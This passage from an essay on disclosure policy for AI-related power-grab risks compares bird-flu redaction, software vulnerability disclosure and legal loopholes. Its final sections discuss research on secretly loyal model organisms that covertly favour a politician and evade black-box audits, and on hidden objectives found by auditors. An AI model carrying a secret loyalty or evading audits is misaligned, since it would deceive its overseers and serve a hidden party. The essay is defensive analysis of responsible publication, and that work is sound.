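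Readers can also argue with a concrete claim. In the LessWrong comments on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, one reader doubted that the subtle political influence in the story would be enough. The reader added that if the leader had a 10% chance of taking over even without the AI's secret loyalty, then the loyalty was a distraction. That objection matters to anyone deciding which safeguard to build first, and nobody could have raised it against a warning that only called AI companies dangerous. But a plotter could also learn from the exchange which steps knowledgeable people doubt.

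Vague warnings are easy to dismiss. In *Securing Medical Research*, the security expert Bruce Schneier describes how this happened with software companies. At first, researchers who found flaws told the companies privately, and the companies often ignored them. When researchers announced that a flaw existed but withheld the details, companies called it theoretical. Quick repairs became normal only after researchers began to publish full details and sometimes working code.

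This argument is weaker for power grabs than for software. The code proved that a flaw was real, but nobody can harmlessly demonstrate a coup. A legislature may also take years to fix a flaw, whereas a software company can send a repair to all its customers within weeks.

Details can mislead defenders, too. Each added detail makes a scenario more convincing but less likely to happen exactly as described. The AI Futures Project warns against relying too heavily on its scenario when designing policy, since the culprit could be a head of state or a small group, and might not need secret loyalties. A legislator focused on a story about a chief executive might write a law that gives a president more control over the company.

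A short invented example of a single failure, like those in the box by Davidson and colleagues, gives readers something specific to picture and fix. It avoids most of these problems because it has no long sequence for readers to copy or draw too many lessons from.

### The bird flu papers

The best-known attempt to publish conclusions without the dangerous details concerned H5N1 bird flu. By May 2012 the virus had killed 357 of the 604 people with confirmed infections (Gottron and Shea, 2012, *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*), but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 two research groups with American government funding made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin submitted its paper to *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam submitted its paper to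 *Science*. The agency that funded the work realised that the results could be misused only after the journals had the papers.

The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the papers. Its members and advisers spent five and a half weeks on them, exchanging hundreds of emails and holding more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. On 21 November 2011 the board advised the journals to print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and data that would let others repeat the experiments. It also wanted the authors to add more about the public health benefits and their safety precautions.

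The board had never made such a request, and the journals were free to refuse it. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reports that Fouchier's group disagreed but sent *Science* a revised version. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reports that both editors said they would decide once the government explained how genuine researchers could get the missing details.

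The government never managed to set up such a scheme. Somebody would have had to store the details, decide who qualified to see them, and punish anyone who passed them on. Scientists also discuss unpublished results at seminars and conferences, so restrictions that start when a paper reaches a journal may come too late. A list of approved readers would probably also have favoured established laboratories. The virologist Vincent Racaniello, quoted in *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill* (Zimmer, 2011), objected that the best experiments often come from unknown scientists who take an interest in a problem.

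American export rules were another obstacle. They exempt research that scientists ordinarily share openly, but Gottron and Shea explain that the exemption can lapse if the government requires a security review before publication. A laboratory might then need a licence to discuss the work with a foreign student. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, some of whom were members of the board, recall in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2013) that the board eventually learned the journals would have to publish all of the methods and results or none.

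Keeping the results secret could also have harmed international cooperation. Countries that supply flu samples expect to share in the benefits of the research, and might have stopped sending samples. In February 2012 a group of experts at the World Health Organization recommended publishing both papers without cuts.

The board met again in late March to consider revised papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further changes. By then they had seen new data on the virus in the wild, received a classified security briefing, and heard from one author that the altered virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. The majority concluded that neither paper would enable misuse in the near term, and that both might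 help health officials watch for dangerous strains.

The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could directly help someone do harm. They also doubted that it would help surveillance soon, because flu might evolve differently in nature and focusing too much on the published mutations could distract from others. The AI Futures Project has the same worry about its own scenario.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June. Both papers had been revised but included all the genetic data. *Nature*'s editors said that in future they would not consider redacting key findings or limiting a paper to selected readers, according to Government Executive's *One of two nearly censored bird flu papers published* (2012). The editors of *Science* still supported an international system for sharing sensitive details with people who needed them.

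Since nobody printed a redacted version, we can't tell from this case whether leaving out the methods would have stopped anyone from making the virus. The case is better evidence of how hard it is to redact a finished paper when hundreds of people around the world have a legitimate use for the details. It also shows that experts can disagree about whether a paper is safe to print, since a third of the eighteen disagreed with the rest after reading the same paper and hearing the same briefing.

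Redaction went more smoothly in October 2013, when the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers reporting a botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. The researchers had raised the danger themselves, and the journal let them withhold the toxin's genetic sequence. Casadevall and colleagues knew of no earlier redaction for security reasons in the life sciences. They praised the decision and expected the redaction to be temporary, since somebody would probably develop an antitoxin. But they asked who would be able to see the sequence and when the secrecy would end.

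Part B of the invented draft is an easier case than the flu papers because only a few people in one ministry need the clause, and nobody has to repeat an experiment. The remaining difficulty is whom those people report to.

### Whether AI can fill the gaps

Even in 2011, people doubted that removing the methods would achieve much. Time's *Should Journals Describe How Scientists Made a Killer Flu?* suggested that a dedicated reader might work out the methods from the conclusions alone. Schneier argued more generally that once a result is public, other researchers can reconstruct the details much more easily. Withholding publication can also reveal information. In 1940 American physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred from the missing papers that a bomb project was under way. He told Stalin, who took the warning seriously.

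AI models could make this sort of inference faster and cheaper, but direct evidence is scarce. It is hard to find public experiments from 2025 or 2026 that give a model a redacted report and measure how much it can restore, and none seems to concern power grabs.

Some related results suggest that redaction is becoming less effective. As earlier chapters described, models can sometimes complete a text that researchers removed from their training data, and they help novices a great deal with computer-based problems. Models like Anthropic's Mythos are also so good at finding software flaws that a hint of a flaw may now be nearly as useful as the details were when Schneier was writing. But none of these cases involved reconstructing missing steps in a political analysis.

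How well a redaction works probably depends on what the author removed. A model can infer what follows from general knowledge, but it can't infer an arbitrary fact that exists only in an unpublished file. If the ministry's contract is confidential, removing the clause from Part B still protects it. If the contract is online, a model with a search tool may find it, using Part A's description of the weakness to guide the search.

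Part C is the reverse case. A model asked to supply the missing sequence would certainly produce something, since the steps draw on history and general reasoning, but a plotter would find it harder to tell whether the result was any good. Experts have critiqued the institute's version, so withholding it denies the plotter a sequence that has been checked, even if a model can guess most of the steps.

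Schneier thinks technical difficulty protects a secret only for a while, since work that once took a doctorate eventually becomes a school project. An author should therefore compare how long a redaction is likely to keep the details secret with how long the fix will take. Six months of secrecy is enough if a lawyer can correct a contract in three months, but of little use if the fix requires a constitutional amendment.

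The researcher can test a redaction before relying on it. Suppose the government has twenty ministries. The researcher gives the edited Part A to several AI models with web search and asks twenty times in total which ministry has the problem. Random guessing would be right about once. If the models name the right ministry twelve times, the redaction has failed, and the researcher needs to remove more of the context. Part C is unsuitable for this test because a successful reconstruction would be an operational plan.

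Black bars are a poor way to redact because their length and the words around them help a reader or a model guess what they cover. It is safer to delete the passage and rewrite the remaining text so that it doesn't depend on what was removed.

### Editing the draft

After the flu dispute, NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) listed questions for deciding when a paper might need unusual handling: whether the harm would be substantial, whether it could come soon, whether countermeasures are inadequate, and whether someone could misuse the work with little further information and only accessible expertise. Authors can then change the paper's content, timing or distribution. The board was writing about viruses, but its questions suit the three parts of the draft well.

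Part A stays because a plotter who read it would still have to work out nearly everything. The researcher can make it more concrete with an invented example: a ministry buys an AI system that must follow "all lawful instructions from the minister", but the contract doesn't say who decides whether an instruction is lawful. A lawyer can then check a real contract for the same gap and use the model clause to fix it.

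Part B reveals a weak point that a head of government could exploit with the powers they already have. But one body can apply a countermeasure, so the clause and the ministry's name go to that body, and the public report omits them. Who exactly should receive them, and when, is a separate decision.

The researcher should cut Part C because it leaves readers little to work out, the harm could be very large, and no single change would make it safe to print. Before cutting it, the researcher should note which check would stop each step. Any checks that should be public can go into Part A, grouped by the office responsible so that their order doesn't reveal the sequence of steps. If the list still reveals the sequence, the researcher should send each office only its own checks.

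Without Part B, readers, including journalists, cannot verify that the flaw exists in a real contract. Without Part C, the early reader who called the danger far-fetched may still think so. Defenders also lose the full sequence, which might show that two safeguards depend on the same official, so that both would fail if that official joined the plot. Offices that each looked only at their own check would miss this. The researcher can partly make up for the loss by adding a general recommendation to Part A that no two safeguards should depend on the same person.

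## Choosing a route: private notice, delay or open publication

For Part B, the researcher still has to decide who should receive the ministry's name and the clause, how long to give them, and what to do if they ignore the warning. Computer security researchers face the same decisions when they find a flaw in someone else's software. They usually follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they first tell whoever can fix the flaw and then tell the public after a set time.

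### How security researchers report a flaw

A typical case goes like this:

1. **Report.** The finder privately describes the flaw to the vendor, meaning the company or volunteers responsible for the software.
2. **Acknowledgement.** The vendor confirms that it has the report and checks whether the flaw is real.
3. **Deadline.** The finder tells the vendor when the details will become public.
4. **Fix.** The vendor writes a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw, and sends it to users.
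5. **Publication.** The finder publishes the details, so that users know why they should install the patch and other developers can avoid the same mistake.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* adds 30 days after a timely patch so that users can install it. If a vendor fixes a flaw on day 47, for example, the details come out on day 77. A vendor that has nearly finished can ask for 14 more days. If there is still no patch, Project Zero publishes anyway. When attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets 7 days instead of 90.

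CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, passes vulnerability reports from finders to vendors. According to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it publishes after 45 days whether or not a patch exists, but allows longer when the fix is hard, such as a change to an industry standard. It tells vendors its publication plans in advance and publishes their side if they disagree. It may also give early notice to anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, including vendors whose products are safe. It gives the vendor the finder's name unless the finder objects.

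CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* says that when a vendor doesn't reply, some finders warn it and then publish, while others ask CERT/CC to help make contact. The security company VulnCheck normally allows vendors 120 days, without extensions, but its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* says this timetable may no longer apply if a vendor announces that it won't fix the flaw.

In July 2025 Project Zero began publishing a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw to a vendor. The notice gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no information about the flaw (Willis, 2025).

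### Whether a deadline speeds up the fix

The economic argument for deadlines is that vendors don't bear all the harm their delays cause. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, models a public body that sets a deadline and a vendor that decides how to respond. Without a deadline, the vendor usually releases its patch later than is best for society, so the public body can help by shortening the wait.

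For example, suppose an unfixed flaw costs customers $10,000 a week and costs the vendor a fifth as much in lost business. Finishing the patch a week sooner would cost $5,000 in overtime. The vendor won't spend $5,000 to save $2,000, even though its customers would save $10,000. Now suppose publication would raise the customers' losses to $50,000 a week. The vendor would then lose $10,000 a week, so it pays for the overtime and finishes before the deadline. If it misses the deadline anyway, its customers lose $50,000 a week instead of $10,000.

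In a 2010 paper with Ramayya Krishnan and Yubao Yang, Arora and Telang also examined what vendors do in practice. Using records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus, they estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. However, according to a 2016 post on the blog Shape of Code, which plotted data the four had shared covering 2001 to 2003, the raw curves contradict the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. The two findings could both be right. If finders tend to report the worst flaws privately and vendors fix the worst flaws first, privately reported flaws would seem to get patched faster until someone adjusted for severity.

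Most vendors in recent records meet a deadline, but some don't. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2026) lists 46 reports from 2026 whose 90 days had run out by 3 November. Vendors had resolved 37 in time and three more within the next two weeks. Six were still open, and five of those concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products, so a fix isn't guaranteed even when the finder and the vendor belong to the same company. Nobody can tell from the log how many vendors would have acted without a deadline.

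### Whether publication brings attacks forward

Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra studied what attackers do with published flaws. Their 2015 paper, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws that finders announced to everyone at once with flaws that finders first reported privately. It used 2.4 billion alerts from security systems at 960 firms. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's summary of the paper.

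Publishing flaws immediately made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more firms, but the attacks also ended sooner and their total number was about the same. In an article for the LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra infer that publication also speeds up countermeasures, and that attackers then move on to other flaws. Their earlier analysis of the same 960 firms, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, found slightly fewer attacks after immediate publication. Flaws were not randomly assigned to the two routes, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of flaw that people choose to publish.

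Publication had a larger effect in periods when finders reported many flaws, perhaps because attackers take advantage of busy defenders. This is a reason not to publish a political weakness during an election campaign or a parliamentary recess.

Private reporting had better results in a related study. Some companies pay people who find security flaws to report them privately to the company instead of announcing them. In *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey examined two years of alerts and found that flaws disclosed this way were less likely to be exploited, and that attacks on them spread less and were fewer in total.

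The worst results come from publishing exploit code, which is software that carries out an attack. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* used data from nearly 500 organisations on flaws published between 2017 and 2020. When exploit code came out first, organisations took about 10 days longer on average to deal with the flaw. Among exploited flaws, there was nearly 15 times as much attack activity against those with public code as against those without it. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* reports that publishing code before a patch gives attackers a 98-day lead over defenders. The code probably didn't cause all of this, since people are more likely to write it for flaws that were attractive to attackers anyway. But the figures are evidence against the idea that a working demonstration makes users respond faster.

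An unchanged total number of attacks is not very reassuring when the attacks are power grabs. Hackers attack companies repeatedly, and companies that lose data can usually recover. A plotter may need to succeed only once, and may then control the people who would have fixed the weakness. An attempt that comes before the repair instead of after it is therefore worse than it would be in software, which favours private notice wherever somebody can make the repair quickly.

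### Thousands of flaws at once

In April 2026 Anthropic and twelve technology partners began Project Glasswing to find software flaws with the Claude Mythos Preview model before attackers could. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the participants found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, and that the project later expanded to about 150 more organisations.

Anthropic follows the usual convention of publishing details of a software flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. But open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, couldn't keep up. As of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, which had patched 97 (6%), according to company figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). *Project Glasswing Update* (eido-askayo, 2026) reports that 75 of 530 flaws rated high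 or critical had been patched.

These rates look worse than they are, because Anthropic had announced the project only 45 days earlier and most of the deadlines had probably not passed. But eido-askayo also relays that several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, and that a serious flaw took about two weeks on average to patch. The 90-day convention depends on flaws being slow to find, which is no longer true with AI. A maintainer who received ten serious flaws at once and fixed them one at a time would need twenty weeks, well beyond the deadline.

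Outsiders also found the repairs hard to follow. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that the company was withholding details and asking people to trust it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, notes that the company's public ledger of flaws was then not updated from 22 May until about the start of September.

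A policy institute could cause the same congestion on a smaller scale if it used a model to read every government contract. The model might find two hundred weak clauses, and the ministry may have only three lawyers who can correct them. The institute should send the worst clause first, with a drafted replacement.

Anthropic took a different route with HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand attacks from quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard, but nobody had deployed it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced on 28 July that Mythos Preview had found an attack that significantly weakened the scheme. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and $100,000, and that people mainly managed the project and checked computations.

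Anthropic had academics check the result and told the US government and industry partners before publishing, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. But no users needed time to install a patch, and anyone considering HAWK needed to hear about the weakness. The American standards agency NIST runs a public review to bring such weaknesses to light, and researchers had already broken an earlier candidate in about an hour on a laptop. The technology site PostQuantum.com reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement. Leiden University, which employs some of those designers, presented the finding in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) as a sign of both AI's promise and the difficulty of keeping communications secure.

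The political equivalent of HAWK is a bill that parliament hasn't passed or a standard contract that no ministry has signed. A plotter can't yet exploit a gap in either one, and the drafters can close it by editing the text. If the researcher had found the clause in a draft contract, open publication would have been reasonable, as long as no signed contract contained the same clause.

### Laws with bugs in them

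Schneier has long argued that laws can be hacked much as software can. His 2023 book *A Hacker's Mind* defines a hack as something a system's rules allow but its designers neither intended nor expected. Tax lawyers search the tax code for such loopholes, and a legislature that closes one is in effect patching the law. But people who profit from a loophole can lobby the legislature to keep it, and if they succeed, the hack becomes a normal part of the system. Schneier expects AI to find loopholes much faster than legislatures can close them. He also thinks drafters could use the same AI to test bills before they pass, which would eventually favour defenders, but existing laws would remain exposed in the meantime.

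*Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) defines a narrower class, named after the zero-day, a security flaw that the vendor doesn't yet know about. A legal zero-day is a new discovery about how existing law works that comes from outside the legal system, takes effect at once without litigation, causes serious disruption, and takes weeks or months to put right.

Their main example is from Australia, whose constitution has barred dual citizens from Parliament since 1901. In 2017 several members turned out to hold a second citizenship, often without having known it. The deputy prime minister lost his seat, the government's majority was in danger, and the disruption lasted about 18 months. The example fits the definition imperfectly, because the High Court had to rule on several of the cases. But it shows that a flaw can remain in a public text for more than a century before anybody acts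 on it.

To test whether AI could find such flaws, Sadler and Sherburn had lawyers take real legislation and insert a subtle error that broke it, which took 3 to 10 hours per puzzle. They asked six models to find the errors. The best model succeeded 10% of the time, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points, and the others did worse. The models date from spring 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The method is still useful because it tests the skill without producing a list of real weaknesses.

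The clause in Part B has no effect until a leader exploits it, and an official can correct it within weeks, so it is not a legal zero-day. For the same reasons, it is a better candidate for private notice than Australia's rule, which only a referendum could change.

### When publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe explain why disclosing flaws openly works well in software. Vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and it reaches users automatically over the internet. Attackers are also quite likely to find the flaw on their own. Where these conditions don't hold, publication may help attackers more than defenders.

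Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of master keys. In 2003 a researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key that opens every door. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible, but publishing was normal in the researcher's own field, computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that people should check whether two fields have similar defences before applying the habits of one to the other.

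They expect many misuses of AI to resemble the locks, because the weakness is often an ordinary and useful social habit. For example, criminals have exploited people's trust in a familiar voice on the telephone by using AI to imitate a chief executive. Power grabs exploit habits too. An army that obeys its commander is vulnerable to a bad one, but no country wants its army to stop obeying orders.

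Publication favours defenders most when they don't already know about the weakness, a good remedy exists, and one body can apply it everywhere. A gap in a standard contract meets these conditions. A detailed account of how to exploit officials' tendency to defer to a popular leader would give defenders little to act on, because that weakness doesn't meet them.

### When the vendor is a government

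Coordinated disclosure depends on someone being responsible for fixing the flaw, and political flaws often have no such person or body. A constitutional custom has no maintainer, and no organization coordinates reports of constitutional weaknesses as CERT/CC does for software vulnerabilities. An audit office, an ombudsman or a law commission could take on part of that role, but may not have a procedure for receiving such a report.

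Even when a legislature is clearly responsible for fixing a weakness, it may need years to act. Congress reformed the Electoral Count Act about 40 months after a clear public warning. A 90-day deadline would have expired more than three years before the reform, while one long enough to cover the wait would have put little pressure on anyone. A better basis for the deadline is a temporary measure that one official can take sooner, such as a written instruction or a formal legal opinion.

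Fixing a flaw can also reveal it. Attackers routinely compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, and VulnCheck treats any published patch as public disclosure. An amendment to a law is even more revealing, since legislators must explain in public why they want it. A ministry correcting a contract can partly avoid this by including the change in a routine update of all its contracts.

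The most serious difference is that the party to be notified may be the threat. A software vendor nearly always loses when someone exploits its product, but a minister who learns privately that a clause puts the head of government above the courts may see this as an advantage. The minister then has 90 days in which almost nobody else knows about the clause. In the invented example of the slow vendor, the prospect of publication put pressure on the vendor because it shared its customers' losses. A minister who stands to gain from the flaw doesn't have that reason to fix it quickly.

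In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) adapt the software practice to dangerous abilities found in AI models. Companies and independent researchers would report such an ability to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to the agencies able to prepare a defence, before the public heard about them. The proposal is meant to cover abilities such as persuasion and political strategy, as well as hacking and weapons development. It runs into the same problem as the software practice, since O'Brien, Ee and colleagues found that nobody was clearly responsible for some newer risks, such as AI systems that deceive people, and that people who find a danger often have reasons not to report it.

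The government has built little of this. The proposal relied partly on reporting duties in a 2023 executive order, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. The 2026 voluntary framework may include a way to pass warnings to defenders, but outsiders can't tell while its rules remain secret. California's SB 53 applies a narrower version of the idea by requiring large developers to report certain serious incidents to the state's emergency office. Project Glasswing, in which a private company chooses which defenders to help first, is perhaps the closest match in practice.

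A single government coordinator makes sense for a model that helps with hacking, because the government wants to stop the hackers. But if a model is unusually good at planning coups, the coordinator might report to the person most interested in using it. A warning about a power grab therefore needs to go to several recipients who don't answer to the same person.

### A timetable for Part B

For Part B, the institute could write to four people: the ministry's senior procurement lawyer, the head of the national audit office, and two members of the parliamentary committee that oversees procurement, one from the government's party and one from the opposition. Only the lawyer can draft the correction, but each of the others can press the ministry to make it.

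Notifying more people makes it more likely that someone will act, but also that someone will leak. Suppose each recipient has a 30% chance of acting and a 5% chance of leaking the clause, and that they decide independently.

| Recipients | Chance that at least one acts | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 4 | 76% | 19% |
| 10 | 97% | 40% |

Going from one recipient to four raises the chance of action by 46 percentage points and the chance of a leak by 14. Going from four to ten raises each by 21 points. In reality, recipients don't decide independently, and two members of the same party will probably do the same thing. Adding someone from a rival party is therefore more useful than adding another member of the same party, although the rival may also have more reason to leak.

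All four letters should go out at the same time and list all four recipients, so that a minister who wants to suppress the report knows that an opposition politician has a copy. Each letter contains the clause, a paragraph on why it matters, a replacement clause and the deadline, but nothing from Part C.

| Day | What the institute does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Sends the letters |
| 7 | Finds a substitute for anyone who hasn't acknowledged the letter, and publishes a short notice |
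| 30 | Asks the lawyer whether the ministry can correct the clause without new legislation |
| 60 | Asks the audit office what progress the ministry has made |
| 90 | Applies the rule for inaction if the clause is unchanged |
| 30 days after a correction | Publishes the case |

The notice on day 7 follows Project Zero's example but has to give less detail. Naming a product with millions of lines of code reveals little to attackers, but a ministry may have only one AI contract, so naming the ministry would nearly reveal the clause. The institute can announce that it has reported a weakness in a government contract, list the recipients by role, and give the deadline.

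Software users need the 30 days after a correction to install the patch. A corrected contract takes effect immediately, so the audit office can instead use that time to check whether other ministries have signed the same wording.

If the clause leaks or somebody starts giving orders that rely on it, the 90-day delay should shrink to 7 days, as it does for software flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The institute would immediately tell the full committee and the leaders of all the parties, and publish within those 7 days unless the ministry had suspended the clause. Once the clause is public or in use, secrecy would mainly keep the courts and the press from recognising what was happening.

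Before it sends the letters, the institute has to decide what it will do if the recipients don't act, because a deadline with no consequence puts no pressure on anyone. Project Zero's rule is to publish everything. That rule suits a vendor that is slow to fix a flaw, but here the government may want to keep the flaw. The better choice depends partly on whether the head of government has found out about the clause.

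The private notice makes that more likely. The earlier estimate for Part B assumed a 50% chance that the head of government would never have noticed the clause, which made the expected harm from publishing 0.0005, five times the benefit of 0.0001. Suppose that after 90 days there is a 90% chance that the ministry has told the head of government's office. The chance that publication would reveal the clause to them then falls from 50% to 5%, and the expected harm falls to 0.00005, half the benefit.

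But four people have now failed to act, which may mean that publication wouldn't lead to a fix either. If the chance that it would fell from 5% to 2%, the benefit would be 0.00004, slightly less than the harm. The two would then be so close that the institute shouldn't decide by formula alone.

One workable rule is to let the retired judge who has already read the details decide. If the ministry has begun a correction and named a date for finishing it, the judge may allow one extension of up to 60 days. If nobody is correcting the clause and the head of government's office probably knows about it, the institute publishes. If the office probably doesn't know, the institute sends the letter to the leaders of all the parties and announces that a ministry, still unnamed, has ignored a warning. Even with the extension, about thirteen of the head of government's eighteen months would remain, so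 the defenders would have time to use what they learned.

The institute could publish Part A on day 0, unless AI models can identify the ministry from the text. In that case, it should wait until the contract is corrected or day 90, whichever comes first. The delay is useful only because someone is supposed to be fixing the contract in the meantime. If the institute delayed Part A without telling anyone about the clause, the ministry would be just as exposed three months later.

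## Releasing experiments on secretly loyal models

So far the institute has only had to decide what to do with text. Suppose it trains a small model to show that an AI system could quietly take one official's side whenever orders conflict. It would then have to decide what to do with this model organism, its training data and its code, as well as the report.

Experiments on secretly loyal models are more clearly dual-use than written analysis, because the same release can directly help both attackers and defenders. Anyone with a suitable computer can run released code, whereas a plotter who reads about a weakness still has to turn the description into actions. Defenders also benefit more directly. A procurement lawyer can correct a contract after reading one page, but an engineer building a test for secret loyalties needs a secretly loyal model to try it on.

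### A request and a compromise

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper by Joe Kwon, Alfie Lamerton and colleagues, argues that secret loyalties need technical research because they are designed to escape the public scrutiny that can deal with open ones. It also argues that defenders have an advantage because a secretly loyal model favours a particular person or organisation. Auditors therefore know what kind of thing to look for, which they don't if a model has developed bad aims by accident.

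The paper's forum announcement, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, calls for researchers to share model organisms under responsible disclosure standards, but doesn't spell out those standards. One reader commented that this "seems like a very dual use technology". One of the paper's authors, speaking only personally, agreed and suggested a compromise in which researchers release the models and their studies of them without describing how they made the models. The author wanted defences to be mature before real attacks arrive, and knew no better way to achieve this than testing them on artificial cases. The reader replied that this was fair enough.

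The compromise separates the method from the rest, but an experiment of this kind produces five things, and researchers can release or withhold each one separately.

| Release | What an attacker gains | What a defender gains |
|---|---|---|
| The finding | Confidence that it can work, and a list of audits that miss it | A reason to test models, and a warning about weak audits |
| The model | A sample to practise against detectors | A test case with a known answer |
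| The training data | Material to adapt | Examples of what to look for in other data |
| The method | The most direct help with building another | The means to repeat the experiment and guard the stage where tampering happens |
| The detection tool | A chance to check whether it would catch them | A way to check their own models |

Releasing the method for training a secretly loyal model is more dangerous than releasing the model itself, because an attacker can use the method to make a model loyal to anyone. The released model is loyal to whoever the experimenters chose, so a company head who wants a model to serve them has little use for one trained to serve a politician.

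How much a published method helps depends on who reads it. *AI Integrity* (2026) compares likely attackers, and rates states' technical capability as very high and their budgets as almost unlimited. It says insiders have direct access to training systems but only their own expertise, while terrorists are short of both money and expertise. A state could probably develop a method itself. An insider acting alone fits Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" better, since they could apply a method they might not have been able to invent.

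*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that several states will have covert access to leading AI companies through insiders by the time AI automates AI research. If so, some insiders will get expert help from those states regardless of what researchers publish, and defenders will need good tests even more.

### What one study printed and what it removed

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, published by Lamerton and Fabien Roger in May 2026, reports that small models can covertly favour a politician in certain conversations and that most audits limited to conversing with the model do not detect this. The paper calls the politician "A" and redacts harmful passages from its sample conversations, but it includes the training settings.

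These choices look backwards if the aim is to hinder attackers, who will choose their own politician. Removing the name mainly protects the politician from being associated with violent text, which is reason enough to do it. But the name didn't stay secret, because a public forum post about the experiment includes it. Anyone who redacts a paper should also check the related blog post, slides and code.

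Printing the settings is defensible because they are routine choices for people who train models, and other researchers need them to judge the results. The paper does not print the training conversations, which would save an imitator much more work. But legislators have no use for the settings, and auditors could test the finished models without them. The researchers could have shared the settings on request instead of printing them.

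### The price of a missing method

If researchers release a model but not the method used to create it, others can repeat the audits, confirm that a certain test misses the loyalty, and try new tests. But they can't check the researchers' account of how the model became loyal, or find out whether the same method would work on a larger model. A company also can't tell from the model alone which part of its training process to guard.

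A less obvious drawback is that nobody can tell how widely a detector works. Suppose a detector catches nine out of ten released models. If all ten were made the same way, it may be picking up traces of that process and could miss a loyalty installed differently.

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere released AuditBench, a public collection of 56 models trained in several ways to have hidden behaviours. The success of audits varied greatly with the training method. Tools that did well when tested separately often failed to help an automated investigator that had to decide for itself how to use them.

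Labelling the models by method can recover part of what is lost when the methods are withheld. For example, the institute could make twenty models, five by each of four methods, and call the methods A, B, C and D without describing them. If a detector catches every model except the five made with D, its makers know that it fails on that method and can ask for a description of it under a confidentiality agreement. An attacker would learn that some method evades the detector, but would still have to work out what it is.

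Another remedy is to give the full method to an outside group that repeats the experiment and reports publicly whether it worked. Readers would have to trust that group, as they have to trust METR about Anthropic's redacted evidence. Two groups with separate funders would be better than one.

Whether to release a method also depends on how long it would otherwise stay secret. In July 2026, Apart Research and Formation Research held a weekend event at which teams built secretly loyal models or tried to detect them. Applicants needed no previous experience with the subject, according to the Montréal page for Apart Research's *Secret Loyalties Hackathon* (2026), and at least one entrant produced ten secretly loyal models. Withholding a method gains very little if a capable newcomer can reinvent it in a few days. But the entrants had Lamerton and Roger's paper to start from, and worked with small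 public models that nobody was guarding. Their success doesn't show that anyone could do the same to a leading company's model without being caught, so a method for that would be much more worth protecting.

Researchers may soon have to decide whether to release such methods. MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon* describes a mentoring stream in a research training programme, with projects planned on how broad a loyalty can be and how someone could install one without human overseers noticing. Answers to the second question would help companies close gaps in their oversight. They would also be close to instructions for installing a loyalty, so fellows and mentors should agree before the projects start on who will see the results.

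### What defenders have learned

The best evidence that planted flaws help defenders comes from an exercise that Anthropic published in March 2025. Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to do whatever the model believed the automated scoring systems used in AI training would reward. For example, it put chocolate in recipes where nobody would want it, because it had learned that these systems supposedly rewarded chocolate.

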